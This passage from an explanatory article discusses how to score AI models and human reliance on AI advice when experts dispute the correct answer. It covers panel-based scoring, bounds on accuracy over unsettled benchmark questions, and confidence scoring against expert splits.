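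However, the score measures agreement with a particular panel, so an answer based on a misconception earns full marks if most of the panel shares it. The score also depends on who is on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against three panels of 20. The students' median score was 69.1 with a panel of residents, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones.

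The method can also reward caution instead of knowledge. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage found that someone who always chose the midpoint of the scale would have outscored most examinees. They concluded that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended".

The same weakness makes AI scores hard to interpret. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested models on 750 such questions. The older model, GPT-4o, scored 63.6% and o1-preview scored 58.5%, which was surprising given their results on other medical tests. o1-preview may have shown worse clinical judgment, but it could also have lost marks by using the ends of the scale more often.

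Hidden-answer studies could reduce some of these problems by using two-option questions, which have no midpoint, and by collecting the experts' answers after they have exchanged reasons. If the answers are collected earlier, their spread will include careless mistakes that a discussion would have corrected.

### Reporting results both ways

Researchers can also report results with and without the disputed items, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on them. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* does something similar, giving separate accuracy figures for images that three specialists had classified alike before any discussion. But reporting both results lets researchers emphasise whichever they prefer, so they should name the main analysis before they see the data.

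Bounds show how much the disputed items could matter. In their revision of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues settled 1,811 questions and left 689 uncertain. They kept the uncertain ones, with a note of why each is uncertain and what expertise might resolve it. Suppose that a model is right on 70% of the settled questions, or about 1,268. Its accuracy over all 2,500 is lowest if it is wrong on every unsettled question, and highest if it is right on all of them:

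lowest = 1,268 / 2,500 = 51%

highest = (1,268 + 689) / 2,500 = 78%

The range is as wide as the share of unsettled questions, about 28 points. Testing the model more often won't narrow it, but partial agreement among experts can. If experts have reduced a question to two possible answers and the model gave a third, the model is wrong whichever of the two is right. If that happened on 289 of the 689 unsettled questions, the upper bound would fall to 67%.

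Researchers can often compare two models more precisely than these ranges suggest. In an invented example, a second model is right on 1,195 of the settled questions, so its accuracy lies between 48% and 75%, which overlaps almost completely with the first model's range. But if the models gave different answers on only 60 of the unsettled questions, the other unsettled questions can't affect the gap between them, and the first model is ahead by at least 13 questions, whatever the right answers turn out to be.

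Reliance measures can have much wider bounds. Suppose a participant sees 100 AI answers, of which 70 are right, 10 are wrong and 20 are disputed. The participant accepts 3 of the 10 wrong answers and 14 of the 20 disputed ones. The over-reliance rate on the settled items is 30%. With the disputed items included, it could be as low as 3/16, or 19%, if the 14 accepted answers were right and the 6 rejected ones were wrong. It could be as high as 17/24, or 71%, if the reverse were true. The range for a group's average will usually be narrower, because participants make different choices and each disputed answer must be either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.

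### Good reliance without a settled answer

When experts dispute the answer to an item, researchers can't tell whether accepting the AI's answer was over-reliance. They can still ask whether a participant used the advice sensibly, but they need a standard other than agreement with the answer key.

One option is to count a decision as good if it agrees with most experts. This is easy to score, but it penalises participants who side with a reasonable minority. It also encourages participants to guess what most experts would say, much as the debate judges guessed what a question's writer had in mind.

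Another option is to compare participants' confidence with the expert split. If 60% of experts favour answer A, a participant should be about 60% confident in A. Researchers can score a participant's confidence in A, q, with a squared penalty of (1 − q)² when A counts as correct and q² when it doesn't. The table shows the penalties under a key that marks A as correct, and the average penalties if A counts as correct 60% of the time.

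| Confidence in A | Penalty under the majority key | Average penalty against the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

Scoring against the majority answer rewards false certainty. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluations of AI models have the same bias, because single labels favour models that match them over models that report realistic uncertainty. Scoring against the split among experts removes that reward, but it gives almost the same score to someone who knows that experts lean towards A and someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

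Elangovan and colleagues argue that when experts are deeply divided, scoring against the spread of experts' answers can't tell experts from random guessers. This is right if a study uses only closely split items. Adding settled items helps, because a participant who knows nothing will be unsure about those too.

The split is also an unreliable guide to how likely an answer is to be right. If a panel of five votes 3–2 for A, support for A among experts in general could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

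A more direct test is whether participants respond to the quality of the AI's reasons. Experts who disagree about an answer can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. Two radiologists who use different atlases to estimate bone age would both reject an explanation that compared a girl's X-ray with the pictures for boys. Researchers could show some participants the AI's estimate with a sound explanation and others the same estimate with the flawed one. If participants accept the estimate less often with the flawed explanation, they are using the reasons sensibly. Researchers can tell this without knowing the child's true bone age.

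This test has limits too. Experts may disagree about the reasons as well as the answer, and participants may lack the background to spot a flaw that is obvious to experts on both sides. The test also measures only the difference between the two groups. If 90% of participants accept the estimate with the sound explanation and 70% accept it with the flawed one, the flaw has made some difference, but most participants given the flawed explanation still followed the advice.
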